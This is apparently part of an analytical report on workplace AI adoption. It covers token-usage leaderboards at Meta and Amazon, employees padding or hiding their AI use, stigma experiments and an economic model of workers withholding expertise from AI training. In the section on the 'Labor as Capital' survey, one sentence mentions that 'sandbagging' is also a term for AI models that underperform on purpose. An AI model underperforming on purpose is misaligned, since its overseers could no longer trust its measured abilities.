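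The leaderboard disappeared in April, two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee had taken it down without the company asking. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers. In a memo to staff in April, Bosworth warned that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it and that token use was not a measure of impact.

By June, Meta was more worried about the bill. Zhang (张), in *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*, describes a memo to about 6,000 employees that put the cost of Meta's internal AI use in 2026 at billions of dollars. The company was building a central dashboard with alerts for unusual spending and planned token budgets for 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, lists Uber and AT&T among other companies capping employees' use.

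In September Meta told engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts or adoption dashboards. Managers were to consider the quality and speed of their work and the difficulty of the problems they took on. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, reports that the new guidelines dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion. A spokesperson called this a clarification and said that Meta had always judged people by their contributions, but some employees disagreed. Long (龙), in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, writes that the company's performance system had tracked token use among hundreds of other measures. It is therefore easy to understand why employees believed that token use counted, even if no manager ever lowered a rating because of it.

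### How much of the use was padding

The leaderboards existed, and the companies' statements and memos confirm that they later changed course. Nobody has published a count of how many people at Amazon or Meta padded their AI use, or the share of tokens they wasted. The accounts of padding come from a small number of anonymous employees, who may not be typical.

The most detailed accounts come from Gergely's *The Pulse*, in a newsletter for software engineers. An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely they were afraid of being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". They asked an AI model questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes they then threw away, and gave it work that would have been quicker by hand. A few engineers at Meta described massive waste, and one linked some outages to careless AI-generated code. Another suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity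 as training data for its next coding model. These accounts usefully describe how people pad their AI use, but the claim about training data is only a guess about Meta's motives.

Gergely estimated that Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices and perhaps more than $100 million after discounts. Those figures cover all the tokens, and how many were wasted is unknown. MedTech's 31 per cent can't be used to estimate the waste at Meta, because people with a monthly quota for a chat assistant have different reasons to inflate their use than people on a leaderboard for a coding agent.

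Employees have no reason to continue once they reach a quota, which is why so few people at MedTech sent more than 220 queries. A leaderboard has no such stopping point, because an employee's rank depends on how much everyone else uses AI. Agents also make it much easier to inflate usage. At MedTech someone had to submit each filler query, but an agent can keep using tokens while the employee sleeps.

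A dashboard can increase AI use even if it doesn't rank employees. Engineers at Salesforce could look up what any colleague spent on AI, and Gergely heard that many of them worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. If enough people do this, the average rises, and anyone who wants to stay above it has to spend more.

### Padding the count while hiding the time saved

Roy's workmates held back for fear of price cuts, whereas employees at MedTech and Amazon inflated their numbers. Both groups were responding to a measure that affected their interests. The company could learn how fast a machine operator could work from his count of finished pieces, but a count of queries or tokens shows only how much somebody has used a tool, not how quickly the work could be done.

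Tape time at General Electric's Lynn plant had a similar weakness, since operators could raise it by running slow programs. Like GE, companies that measure AI use count an input because useful output is hard to measure. This is a simple form of the multitask problem.

An employee can restrict output and inflate use at the same time. The woman with the weekly report can keep quiet about her five free hours and also run the agent on pointless tasks until her token count looks high enough. The inflated count would help her hide the free hours, because her manager would see an enthusiastic user of AI whose report still seems to take a full day, and might conclude that the agent does not save time.

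### The case for making people use AI

People often avoid a new tool because learning it takes effort now and the benefit comes later, if at all. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's approach but also told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. MedTech's experience fits this. Few employees tried the assistant in its first month, but three times as many had tried it a month after the order.

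MedTech introduced the quota everywhere at once, so there is no branch without it for comparison. Some employees would surely have tried the assistant in April anyway, but a jump from 14.8 to 46 per cent in one month, straight after the threat of a fine, is hard to attribute to anything else.

How much the company gained from these new users is less clear. Employees counted as having tried the assistant if they sent one query, and about four in ten had not sent any by the end of June. Gong and colleagues could not see whether employees used the answers they received. More encouragingly, work-related use held up fairly well when the target was halved to 100. But employees still had a target, so this does not show that they would have continued without one.

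Gong and colleagues conclude that employers should revise a target as they learn how people respond. Their results do not identify the best target or show that a company has to start high and then lower it. The number of first-time users rose briefly in branches that switched to a target of 100, so a lower target may have been enough from the beginning. An employer could also judge a quota by reading a sample of queries. MedTech would have found the groom's speech this way long before the branches complained.

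Shopify, the e-commerce company, built a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are working on, which would make it embarrassing to inflate one's usage. When an employee's spending suddenly jumps, the company cuts off their access until they confirm that the jump was deliberate. Gergely thinks the approach worked well, though that assessment rests largely on Thawar's account.

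Amazon's October memo gives engineers an honest alternative to padding their AI use. If AI does not help with their work, they should document why and tell their manager, which the memo calls "a finding, not a failing". It also advises managers to find out why the lowest tenth of AI users use it so little, and to check that the highest tenth are delivering more. An engineer in the lowest tenth will probably want to see how managers treat the first few people who report such a finding before deciding whether to do the same.

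## Hidden AI use and where the saved time goes

Some employees at Amazon and Meta were inflating their AI use, while workers elsewhere were hiding theirs. Hidden use means using AI for work without telling the employer, whether or not the employer has approved the tool. It overlaps with unsanctioned use, or shadow AI, which means using tools the employer has not approved. Unsanctioned use can also create security problems. An employee who has the company's assistant write a memo and presents it as her own writing is hiding a sanctioned use.

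Hidden AI use is sometimes a modern form of output restriction, but an employee may also hide it because she doesn't want to seem lazy or because the company forbids it. Her reason affects what she is likely to do with the time she saves. If she is trying to avoid a higher target, she will probably keep some of it as slack, but if she is only protecting her reputation, she might fill it with more work.

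### How many workers hide their AI use

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found that 57 per cent of employees admitted using AI in non-transparent ways. The study covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*), and its fieldwork began in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*).

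The 57 per cent combines employees' answers to two questions: how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own, and how often they had avoided revealing that they used AI. It evidently includes people who answered "rarely". Without them, it would drop to about 40 per cent. The figure also seems to cover only employees who use AI, and 27 per cent of employees said they never intentionally did so at work. Even with the "rarely" answers included, the share of all employees would be closer to four in ten.

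Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, surveyed 1,006 US knowledge workers in April and May 2026 and got nearly the opposite result. It found that 94 per cent had used AI in the previous month and nearly 80 per cent were entirely open about it with their managers and peers.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Suppose an employee tells her manager that she uses AI every day, but last year she sent a client an AI-drafted email without saying so. She would count as non-transparent in the Melbourne survey, which asked whether she had ever done such a thing, but she could truthfully tell Atlassian that she is open about using AI. The surveys also took place more than a year apart, and one covered 47 countries while the other covered only the United States. Workers may well have become more open over that time, but showing this would require asking similar people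 the same question twice.

An employee can also be open about using AI but hide how much time it saves. The woman with the weekly report could tell her manager about the agent and still let him believe the report takes eight hours. She would appear in Atlassian's figures as an open user, although she is hiding the fact that matters most for her workload.

### An experiment with 450 freelancers

Surveys of hidden AI use depend on people admitting to it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) instead tested how workers behave when someone who can rehire them sees how much they rely on AI.

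In July 2025 Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After answering, the worker saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it was different. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of the workers would be offered it again for $20. A human-resources specialist scored the workers to help decide who got the offers. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of correct final answers. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task, so they had no official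 reason to avoid the AI.

| | Only accuracy visible | AI reliance also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog simulated what would have happened if the other workers had randomly rejected the same extra share of AI answers. Their gain from using the AI would have fallen from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

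The extra rejections were about as useful as rejecting recommendations at random, but a manager might have taken them for careful checking. This is a problem for anyone who judges human oversight by how often people overrule an AI.

### The price of looking dependent on AI

Almog explains the workers' choices with a simple rule. Let *p* be a worker's confidence that her own answer is right and κ the probability that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below κ. If she expects to lose credit for relying on the AI, she should switch only when

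*p* < κ − λ,

where λ is the expected penalty for one more switch, measured in units of accuracy.

A later part of the experiment gives an idea of how large λ might be. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score profiles of other workers. Part of their pay depended on the accuracy of a partner they had rated, so they should have cared only about accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, but an extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. The workers penalised AI use in others even though they had just worked under an evaluator who could see their own.

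If a worker expected the specialist to apply the same penalty, λ would be 0.36. With κ at 0.85, she would switch to the AI's answer only when her confidence was below 0.49. At a confidence of 0.6, she would keep her own answer even though the AI was much more likely to be right. The rule doesn't fully explain workers' choices, since they also rejected over a third of the AI's corrections when nobody could see their reliance on it. No worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's, and most workers did no better than the AI alone even after seeing its recommendations.

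Almog also investigated what the workers thought heavy AI use would suggest about them. After the task, they chose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile would highlight their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Among workers who expected the feedback to show whether they had used AI more than average, 25.8 per cent chose confidence, compared with 11.9 per cent of the others. Almog had warned this group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which may account for some of the difference.

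About 30 per cent of those workers asked to have their AI use left out of the feedback. The share who wanted it hidden could be higher, because one objection was enough to remove the information for everyone.

Almog tried to reassure half of the visible group by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, but this half avoided the AI just as much as the rest. Some explained that the specialist would now expect more of them, and that they tried to live up to this by using less AI.

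The experiment largely rules out the other reasons for avoiding AI. The share of workers who would be rehired was fixed, so using AI could not reduce the number of jobs. The second job paid twice as much for the same task, so a good result did not lead to a tougher target. That leaves mainly the workers' concern for their image. Because they could not hide their AI use, they could only reduce it. An office worker with the same concern and a private account might use AI just as much without telling anyone.

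### Lower pay and worse ratings

The freelancers had good reason to expect a penalty. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently chose lower pay for workers who used AI than for those who did not. Some decisions were hypothetical, but others affected real payments to gig workers.

A penalty like this can make secrecy worthwhile for someone who would otherwise tell. In the earlier example, the employee valued her secret at $5,000 and would have given it up for a $6,000 bonus. Suppose her manager gave her 30 per cent less because an agent did the work. The bonus would then be $4,200, less than the $5,000 her secret is still worth to her, so she would keep quiet.

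Kim and colleagues found that people cut AI users' pay mainly because they thought these workers put in less effort and contributed less of the central idea. Workers who kept control of the creative core of a task recovered most of the difference in pay. Contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the difference.

The penalty affects opinions as well as pay. A research poster by Reif (2024) described two studies, one of 1,203 people and one of 1,746 that examined managers' hiring decisions. Observers took AI use as a sign of low competence and motivation. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that the research grew to four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Reif began the research after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use generative AI because of what others would think, even when they had no complaint about the results.

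In spring 2026, Atlassian ran an experiment in which 961 US knowledge workers read the same email from an imaginary colleague. Some also saw a note saying that the colleague had used AI. They rated the colleague as ten times lazier than the other readers did, and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the person for a prominent project. The tenfold difference may be less dramatic than it sounds. If 2 per cent of readers thought the colleague lazy without the note and 20 per cent did with it, that would be a tenfold increase, but four in five who saw the note would still not think so. The large drop in recommendations is easier to interpret.

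Readers were somewhat more likely to recommend the colleague when the stated reason for using AI was to support the team and client (51 per cent) than when it was to save the colleague time (43 per cent). Both groups still rated the colleague below one who said nothing about AI.

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), some participants spent their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model for a task.

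In all these experiments people judged strangers or imaginary colleagues, often on a single piece of work. A manager who has worked with someone for five years knows much more about their work, but that doesn't always protect the employee. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI deserved the credit for all his good work, and who thinks this stalled a promotion. Attitudes to AI also differ between workplaces. In Atlassian's experiment the laziness penalty nearly disappeared among participants who said their own teams celebrated AI use, though people who join such teams may have liked AI already.

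### Choosing whom to tell

*The Fabricated Front*, an analysis of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic's AI system conducted with people about their use of AI at work, found that some workers were open about it with colleagues but not with managers. A software developer said that the developers on one team shared their AI tools and methods with each other but "completely hide it from management". Consultants who charged fixed prices hid from clients how much time they saved, but told other consultants how they saved it.

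This resembles the Hawthorne bank wiring room, where the men stopped early in front of one another but worked briskly when the foreman came in. Peers who use the same tools would probably notice anyway, and they can share useful methods in return. A manager, by contrast, can change the workload or the price paid for the work.

Workers also pay attention to what others can detect. One nursery teacher had an AI model write daily observations of children in the style of the teacher's earlier notes, then deleted the dashes that might reveal the AI use. The teacher told no colleagues because of the stigma, and worried that colleagues would notice a drop in quality if the notes were ever handwritten again. Others cannot detect the hours a worker saved the way they can spot a suspicious dash. In 82 per cent of the interview cases where AI obscured how much effort had gone into the work, workers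 created or allowed the false impression. In under 6 per cent, they tried to avoid it.

For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers in December 2024 and January 2025. Some took pride in removing the signs of AI from a text. They saw this as proof of professional skill, because it takes expertise to recognise what is wrong with the draft. But the better they hid their AI use, the less their colleagues could learn from them.

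These interviews are better evidence of how people hide their AI use than of how many do. Those in *The Fabricated Front* lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the participants came from online platforms that recruit people for small paid jobs. Participants may also have been franker with an AI interviewer than they would be with someone from their own company.

### Four reasons to keep quiet

The interviews and experiments suggest four motives for hidden use. These often occur together, but each on its own would lead an employee to hide something different.

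| Motive | What she most wants to hide | What could make her more open |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | That AI did part of the work | Colleagues and managers who respect AI use |
| Fear of higher targets | How little time the work takes | A believable promise to leave targets alone |
| Fear of job loss | How much of her job AI can do | A believable promise of continued employment |
| Rules against the tool | Which tool she used | Permission, or an approved tool that works as well |

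Only the fear of higher targets is the ratchet effect; concern for reputation is a separate motive. An employee who cares only about her reputation might hide her use of an agent but hand in her report after three hours, happy to be known as a fast worker. One who fears a higher target might talk openly about her agent but hold the finished report until Friday.

Concern for reputation is by far the best-supported explanation for hidden AI use. Almog's experiment shows that people change how they work to protect their reputation, and the pay and rating experiments show that the risk is real. It is still unclear how much hidden use this concern explains in ordinary offices, where most of the Americans in Atlassian's survey said they were open about using AI despite the penalty.

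There is much less evidence that workers hide AI use because they fear higher targets, and it comes from a few people's accounts. The clearest case is the worker already quoted from *The Fabricated Front*, who added grammatical mistakes so that people would not start expecting a higher standard. The consultants probably had a similar concern, because a client who learned that a job took half the time might ask for a lower price on the next one. The warehouse experiments also suggest that many employees will not hold back unless it is obvious to them that working faster now will raise their targets later.

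Many workers worry about losing their jobs to AI, but it is harder to link this worry to hidden AI use. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, just under one in five employees at organisations that used AI said it had reduced job security. At least some workers are in real danger. The owner of a small handyman business told the AI interviewer he had realised that his graphic designer was only passing his requests to an AI model, and that he ought to "skip the middleman". He had said nothing to her. A designer who knew this could sensibly hide her AI use, though she might also try to show that her own judgement still mattered. Some surveys link fear of replacement to sabotage of AI projects, which is a different response from using AI in secret.

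Rules lead some people to hide what they do. Nicole Gillespie, who co-wrote the Melbourne study, told HR Grapevine (2025) that "if employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing". In the survey, 67 per cent of employees whose organisations banned generative AI admitted to conduct such as putting company information into public tools, compared with 33 per cent of those whose organisations had no policy. This gap may exaggerate the effect of a ban, because part of the measure was breaking AI policies, which employees without a policy had little opportunity to do. Some employers may also have introduced bans because employees were already misusing the tools.

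A ban also stops some people from using AI at all. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and partially sighted software professionals and found that company policies sometimes prevented them from using AI, even though it could make their work more accessible. Bans cannot account for most of the hidden use, because only 6 per cent of employees in the Melbourne survey reported an outright ban. Uncertainty about the rules is much more common, as more than half had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

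### Workers who keep the time

If the ratchet effect is important, some workers should be saving time with AI and keeping that time as slack. Some say they do. The developer who hid AI from management once finished a task in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer, and used the rest of the day to extend a weekend. Another worker had AI do all the work on a database design and said the job had gone "quite leisurely". A participant in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) spent the time she saved with colleagues and took "two hour lunches" instead of rushing back to her desk.

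Suh and Oh's finding about leisure on the job in South Korea is still the best support for the prediction, but the Melbourne survey offers some broader evidence. In that survey, 72 per cent of employees said they had put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI. That figure again includes those who answered "rarely", and 51 per cent said they did so at least sometimes. Less effort doesn't necessarily mean idle time, since an employee may find each task easier and do more of them.

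The survey also asked how AI had affected workload. At organisations that used AI, workload had fallen for 40 per cent of employees, risen for 26 per cent and stayed the same for the rest. A lighter workload could be slack, or a manager could know about the time saved and have decided to let the employee keep it.

### Workers who take on more

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes a quite different result from eight months of research in 2025 at a US technology company with about 200 employees. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, observed employees at work, followed internal messages and carried out more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

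Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked over more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers started writing code, which added to engineers' work because they had to review and correct some of it. People also sent the AI requests during lunch or just before leaving their desks, which made breaks less restful. They often felt busier, even though individual tasks took less time.

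These employees behaved very differently from Roy's machine operators, who stopped when they reached their quota. One likely reason is that they enjoyed the new work. AI let them do things that had previously required a colleague. A designer, for example, could build a working feature and show it to people. An operator who drilled more holes only got more of the same work and risked a cut in the piece rate.

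But the study also found that expectations rose as people worked faster. Workers in the ratchet model fear this outcome, and here it happened without a formal target and with little sign that employees had held back beforehand. Like the warehouse workers, some of them may not have expected it. If so, they could become more careful once they realise that their extra work has become the normal workload.

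A study of one company can't show what usually happens, and a technology firm with enthusiastic staff is an unlikely place to find resistance to AI. The method may also have missed some slack, because an employee hiding a free afternoon from her manager has little reason to spend it idly in front of a visiting researcher. In the anonymous interviews in *The Fabricated Front*, people can describe a free day, but nobody checks what they did with it.

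### What hours and earnings can show

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours, so they didn't have to rely on workers' own reports of either. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

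This seems to contradict the idea that AI makes people work longer, but it is weak evidence about slack. If the employee with the weekly report saves five hours and spends them reading the news at her desk, her employer still records and pays for a full week, just as it would if she spent them on a new project. Recorded hours would fall only if she went home early and someone recorded it.

The Danish workers had little saved time to hide. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Most of those who saved time said they used it for other work, and few said they took more breaks. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots for small tasks, so the results may not hold for an agent that can complete most of a report.

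American evidence points towards longer hours. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used diaries of how people spent their day and found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Diaries can capture evening work that an employer does not record. But exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, and the people keeping the diaries may not have used it.

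The evidence doesn't support the prediction that workers generally keep the time AI saves them. South Korean workers often seem to, but most of the Danish workers and the employees at the technology company the Berkeley researchers studied put it into other tasks. The developer who kept a day had a separate task that management expected to take that long, so finishing it in 16 minutes left an obvious block of free time. The technology company's employees, who filled their lunch breaks with work, saved time in smaller pieces and always had something else they could start. The weekly report is more like the developer's task, which makes it a good candidate for slack. But once the employee uses her free hours to improve the report, her manager may start to expect the better version every week.

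## An experiment and a model of withholding expertise from AI

An employee who hides how much time AI saves her is usually protecting her reputation or her free hours. She may also want to keep her methods to herself, because an employer with detailed records of her work could train an AI system to take over part of it. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) studied this motive in *Labor as Capital*, using an experiment on US workers and a mathematical model.

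The three economists use the term knowledge supply for the recorded part of a worker's labour. Once an employer records a salesperson's calls, the judgement she has always used on them becomes part of her knowledge supply, because an AI system can learn from the recordings. Record-playback captured machinists' movements in a similar way, but AI can also learn from conversations, documents and screen activity. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) cite a company that gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most.

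The September 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital* reports on 1,038 full-time workers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The March 2026 version has 971 participants and a more precise test of what people do when money is at stake.

### What workers know and what employers record

In the 2025 draft, more than 80 per cent of workers said they knew things their employers had not written down, in areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, and at least 40 per cent said they had a lot of this knowledge. About 60 per cent also said their prompts on personal AI accounts contained work-related information that would be useful to their employer.

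Among participants, 82 per cent said their employer already tracked their performance, 70 per cent said it monitored their communications, and 26 per cent reported screenshots or screen recordings. US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over these records. Few participants seemed to have thought about the records' value for AI, and only 9 per cent correctly answered all three questions about the role of human examples in training AI systems.

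### Two videos about AI at work

Each participant watched one of two animated videos, chosen at random. Both lasted about two minutes and explained that AI can handle difficult customers, file expense reports and prepare slides. One also explained that AI systems learn these tasks from records of people at work, such as recorded calls and screen activity.

The second script also warned viewers that a model trained on their data could go on using their expertise after they left their job, so the experiment measures the effect of a warning as well as of a fact. Viewers took in some of the message. On average, they answered 1.6 of three later questions about training data correctly, compared with 1.0 in the other group.

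The researchers then asked participants what they would be willing to share with their main employer and how they would change their behaviour if the employer monitored them.

| What participants said | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
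| Unwilling to share unofficial messages about work | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Unwilling to share personal AI prompts about work | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Would do worse work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% |

Across the first five answers, the average refusal rate was 12.8 per cent without the warning and 17.2 per cent with it, a statistically significant rise of about a third. Most people in both groups were not opposed to sharing. Cullen and colleagues call the changes in the last three rows sandbagging, a word that AI researchers also use for models that underperform on purpose. The combined rise in sandbagging was not statistically significant, and the warning had almost no effect on the quality of work people said they would do.

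These answers are all stated intentions. Someone who tells a researcher that she would refuse to document her work doesn't have to face her manager afterwards.

### Refusing $10

The researchers could observe real decisions on Prolific, where members earn money by answering surveys. Companies are developing AI systems that imitate survey-takers, so a participant's answers could help train a competitor for her own paid work.

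In the 2025 draft, the researchers asked participants for permission to use that day's answers to develop AI. About 8 per cent of those given the warning refused, compared with 5.1 per cent of those not given it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The 2026 version found much stronger resistance. This time the warning told participants that AI could learn from their own survey responses, according to a summary in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. When the researchers offered a $10 bonus for past survey data, 41 per cent of those who had seen the warning turned it down, compared with 25 per cent of the others. With about 485 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is roughly 10 to 22 percentage points. People who had seen the warning were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing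 pay.

It is unclear why refusals were so much more common in 2026, even in the group without the warning and even though refusing meant giving up money. The offer of a bonus may have made the data seem more valuable, or the question may have covered more of it. The warning may have had a larger effect because people respond more strongly when told that AI can copy the work they are doing at that moment.

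Even a small expected loss of future income can justify turning down $10. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the inequality used earlier for slack implies that refusing is worthwhile for anyone who expects sharing to cost her more than 10 cents a week. But one person's answers would add little to a system trained on hundreds of people's, so her refusal would protect little of her income. Some participants may have refused on principle, or because the warning made them think about privacy. The experiment shows that the warning changed what people did, but it cannot separate these motives from fear for their future earnings.

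### A model with two periods

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period the firm agrees a wage with each worker, who then decides how much of her knowledge to contribute. Her output equals her contribution, *k*, which can be at most θ. The firm records their work in the first period and uses the records to train an AI system that can produce α(*k*) in each worker's job. Without records, α is zero, and it never falls when workers contribute more.

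In the second period, if the firm and the worker cannot agree, the firm can fall back on the AI, or on a less skilled worker who uses it. Each side of a wage bargain gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of whatever the deal adds. The worker's share, γ, measures her bargaining power. She has nothing to fall back on, so her wage without AI is γθ. If the AI is worse at the job than she is, her wage with AI is

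γ(θ − α(*k*)).

Suppose she can produce 10 and the two sides have equal bargaining power, so γ is one half. Without AI she earns 5 and the firm keeps 5. Now suppose the firm has trained an AI that can produce 4. The firm would have 4 without her, so her work adds only 6. She gets half of that, or 3, and the firm keeps 7. She still does the job and the AI sits unused, so total output is still 10 and the AI's only effect is to improve the firm's bargaining position.

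### Why an informed worker holds back

A worker who understands this chooses *k* in the first period to make the following as large as possible:

*w* − *c*(*k*) + ψγ(θ − α(*k*)).

Here *w* is her first wage, and *c*(*k*) is the burden of holding back, such as having to keep work off recorded channels. The weight on the second period, ψ, can be more than 1 if that period stands for many years of work.

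Two features of the model give the worker a reason to withhold what she knows. The firm does not know what she knows, so it cannot write a contract that pays her for revealing it. The two sides also cannot commit in the first period to a wage for the second. When she decides how much to reveal, her first-period wage is already set, so her choice affects only her second-period wage.

Suppose she is the only worker and the AI can reproduce 40 per cent of what she reveals, so that α(*k*) = 0.4*k*. With ψ at 1, each unit she hides raises her later wage by 0.2, and she will hide it if doing so costs her less than that. The firm expects her to hold back and offers a lower first wage. If hiding is free, the totals over two periods look like this:

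| | Worker's pay | Firm's profit | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 |
| AI, worker unaware | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 20 |
| AI, worker can hide 4 units | 3 + 3.8 = 6.8 | 3 + 6.2 = 9.2 | 16 |
| AI, worker can hide everything | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 10 |

The firm gains from AI only while the worker is unaware. When she can hide 4 units, the firm loses 2 in the first period, gains only 1.2 in the second and ends up with less than it would without AI. She also does worse than when she is unaware. She would gain by promising to share everything, but once paid she would have reason to break the promise. In the full model, the first-period wage also reflects what both sides expect in the second period. This changes the split, but in the last two rows both sides still end up with less than 10.

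Cullen and colleagues prove that if withholding is free and can be complete, and the AI never outperforms the workers, then the firm and every worker are worse off than without AI. The last row is an example. It is an extreme case because output in the model equals knowledge, so a worker who hides everything produces nothing, which a real employer would soon notice. The third row, in which a worker does her job adequately but keeps her best methods to herself, is more realistic.

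If the firm in that row could promise not to train AI on its workers' records, it would earn 10 instead of 9.2, as in the first row. But the worker would have to believe the promise, as with a promise to leave piece rates unchanged.

### One expert or ten colleagues

A worker has much less reason to withhold expertise if many colleagues do the same job. Suppose ten workers contribute equally to an AI that can produce 4. If one of them hides everything she knows, the AI can still produce 3.6, and her later wage rises from 3 to only 3.2, whereas the lone expert's would rise from 3 to 5. A small cost of hiding would therefore be enough to deter the worker with nine colleagues.

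Cardella and Depew's participants faced a similar choice when a pay cut depended on the whole group's output. In the model, each worker's choice can also affect the others. If colleagues have already taught the AI most of what it needs, a worker who shares her knowledge does little further harm, so she has little reason to go to the trouble of hiding it. If they have all withheld their knowledge, her records could do much more harm. Two similar offices could therefore settle into different habits, with workers sharing in one and withholding in the other.

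Each survey-taker in the $10 experiment was one of many, which is when people have the least reason to refuse under the model. This casts some doubt on how well the experiment fits the theory.

### Three rules for work records

Cullen and colleagues asked the participants who had seen the warning for their views on three alternatives to employers owning work data. In the 2025 draft, 64 per cent supported each worker owning and selling her own data according to the chart, or about 70 per cent according to the text. Collective ownership and a ban on using work data to develop AI each had 46 per cent support. Support was not very deep, since about seven in ten would not have given up any pay for the policy they were considering.

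The policies rank differently in the model. Suppose a firm has three identical workers, each able to produce 10, and can train an equally good AI from the records of any one of them. The table gives each worker's second-period wage, followed by the firm's profit on her job, assuming equal bargaining power and that everyone shared fully in the first period.

| Rule | AI can produce 4 | AI can produce 12 |
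|---|---|---|
| Firm owns the records | 3 and 7 | 0 and 12 |
| Ban on surveillance | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Each worker owns her records | 3 and 7 | 0 and 12 |
| Workers own the records together | 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 |

A ban on surveillance gives workers the same wage they would have without AI, and they have no reason to hide anything. But nobody benefits from the AI when it is better than the workers. In the model, the ban ends AI development. The ban described in the survey was milder because companies could still hire people specifically to produce training data.

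Individual ownership lets a worker withdraw her records if she and the firm cannot agree. This removes her reason to withhold expertise, because the firm needs her consent to use what she reveals. But it does not protect her wage in this example, because the firm can train the same AI on the other two workers' records if she withdraws hers. The firm's fallback is still 4, and she still earns 3. Even if she had all the bargaining power, she would earn 6 instead of the 10 she would have had without AI.

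Economists call the workers' records substitutes because one person's records add less when the firm already has someone else's. This matters even if the records aren't identical. If either of two workers' records would produce an AI of quality 3, and both together would produce one of quality 4, each worker can claim credit only for the one unit her records add to the other's. Their claims total 2, although the records together are worth 4. Each worker who agrees to sell also leaves the firm better off if the others refuse, which weakens their bargaining position. She has no reason to count their losses in her price.

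The 2025 experiment provides some evidence of this pressure. Participants named the payment they would need for a 100-minute survey that would help AI imitate them. A randomly chosen half also read that the researchers might use other people's data if their price was too high. Among people who had not seen the warning about AI, the average price was $49 without this reminder and $37 with it. Among those who had seen the warning, the average was $63 without the reminder and $42 with it. The warning had no statistically significant effect on price, with or without the reminder.

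Individual ownership can suit the firm well. In the example with an AI that can produce 4, each worker contributes fully in the first period, and the firm pays lower wages in the second. Its profit per worker is 12, the same as when the workers were unaware. The workers' favourite policy would help them much more if each had rare knowledge. A lone expert who owned her records could return the firm's fallback to zero and earn 5, or 6 if the AI could produce 12.

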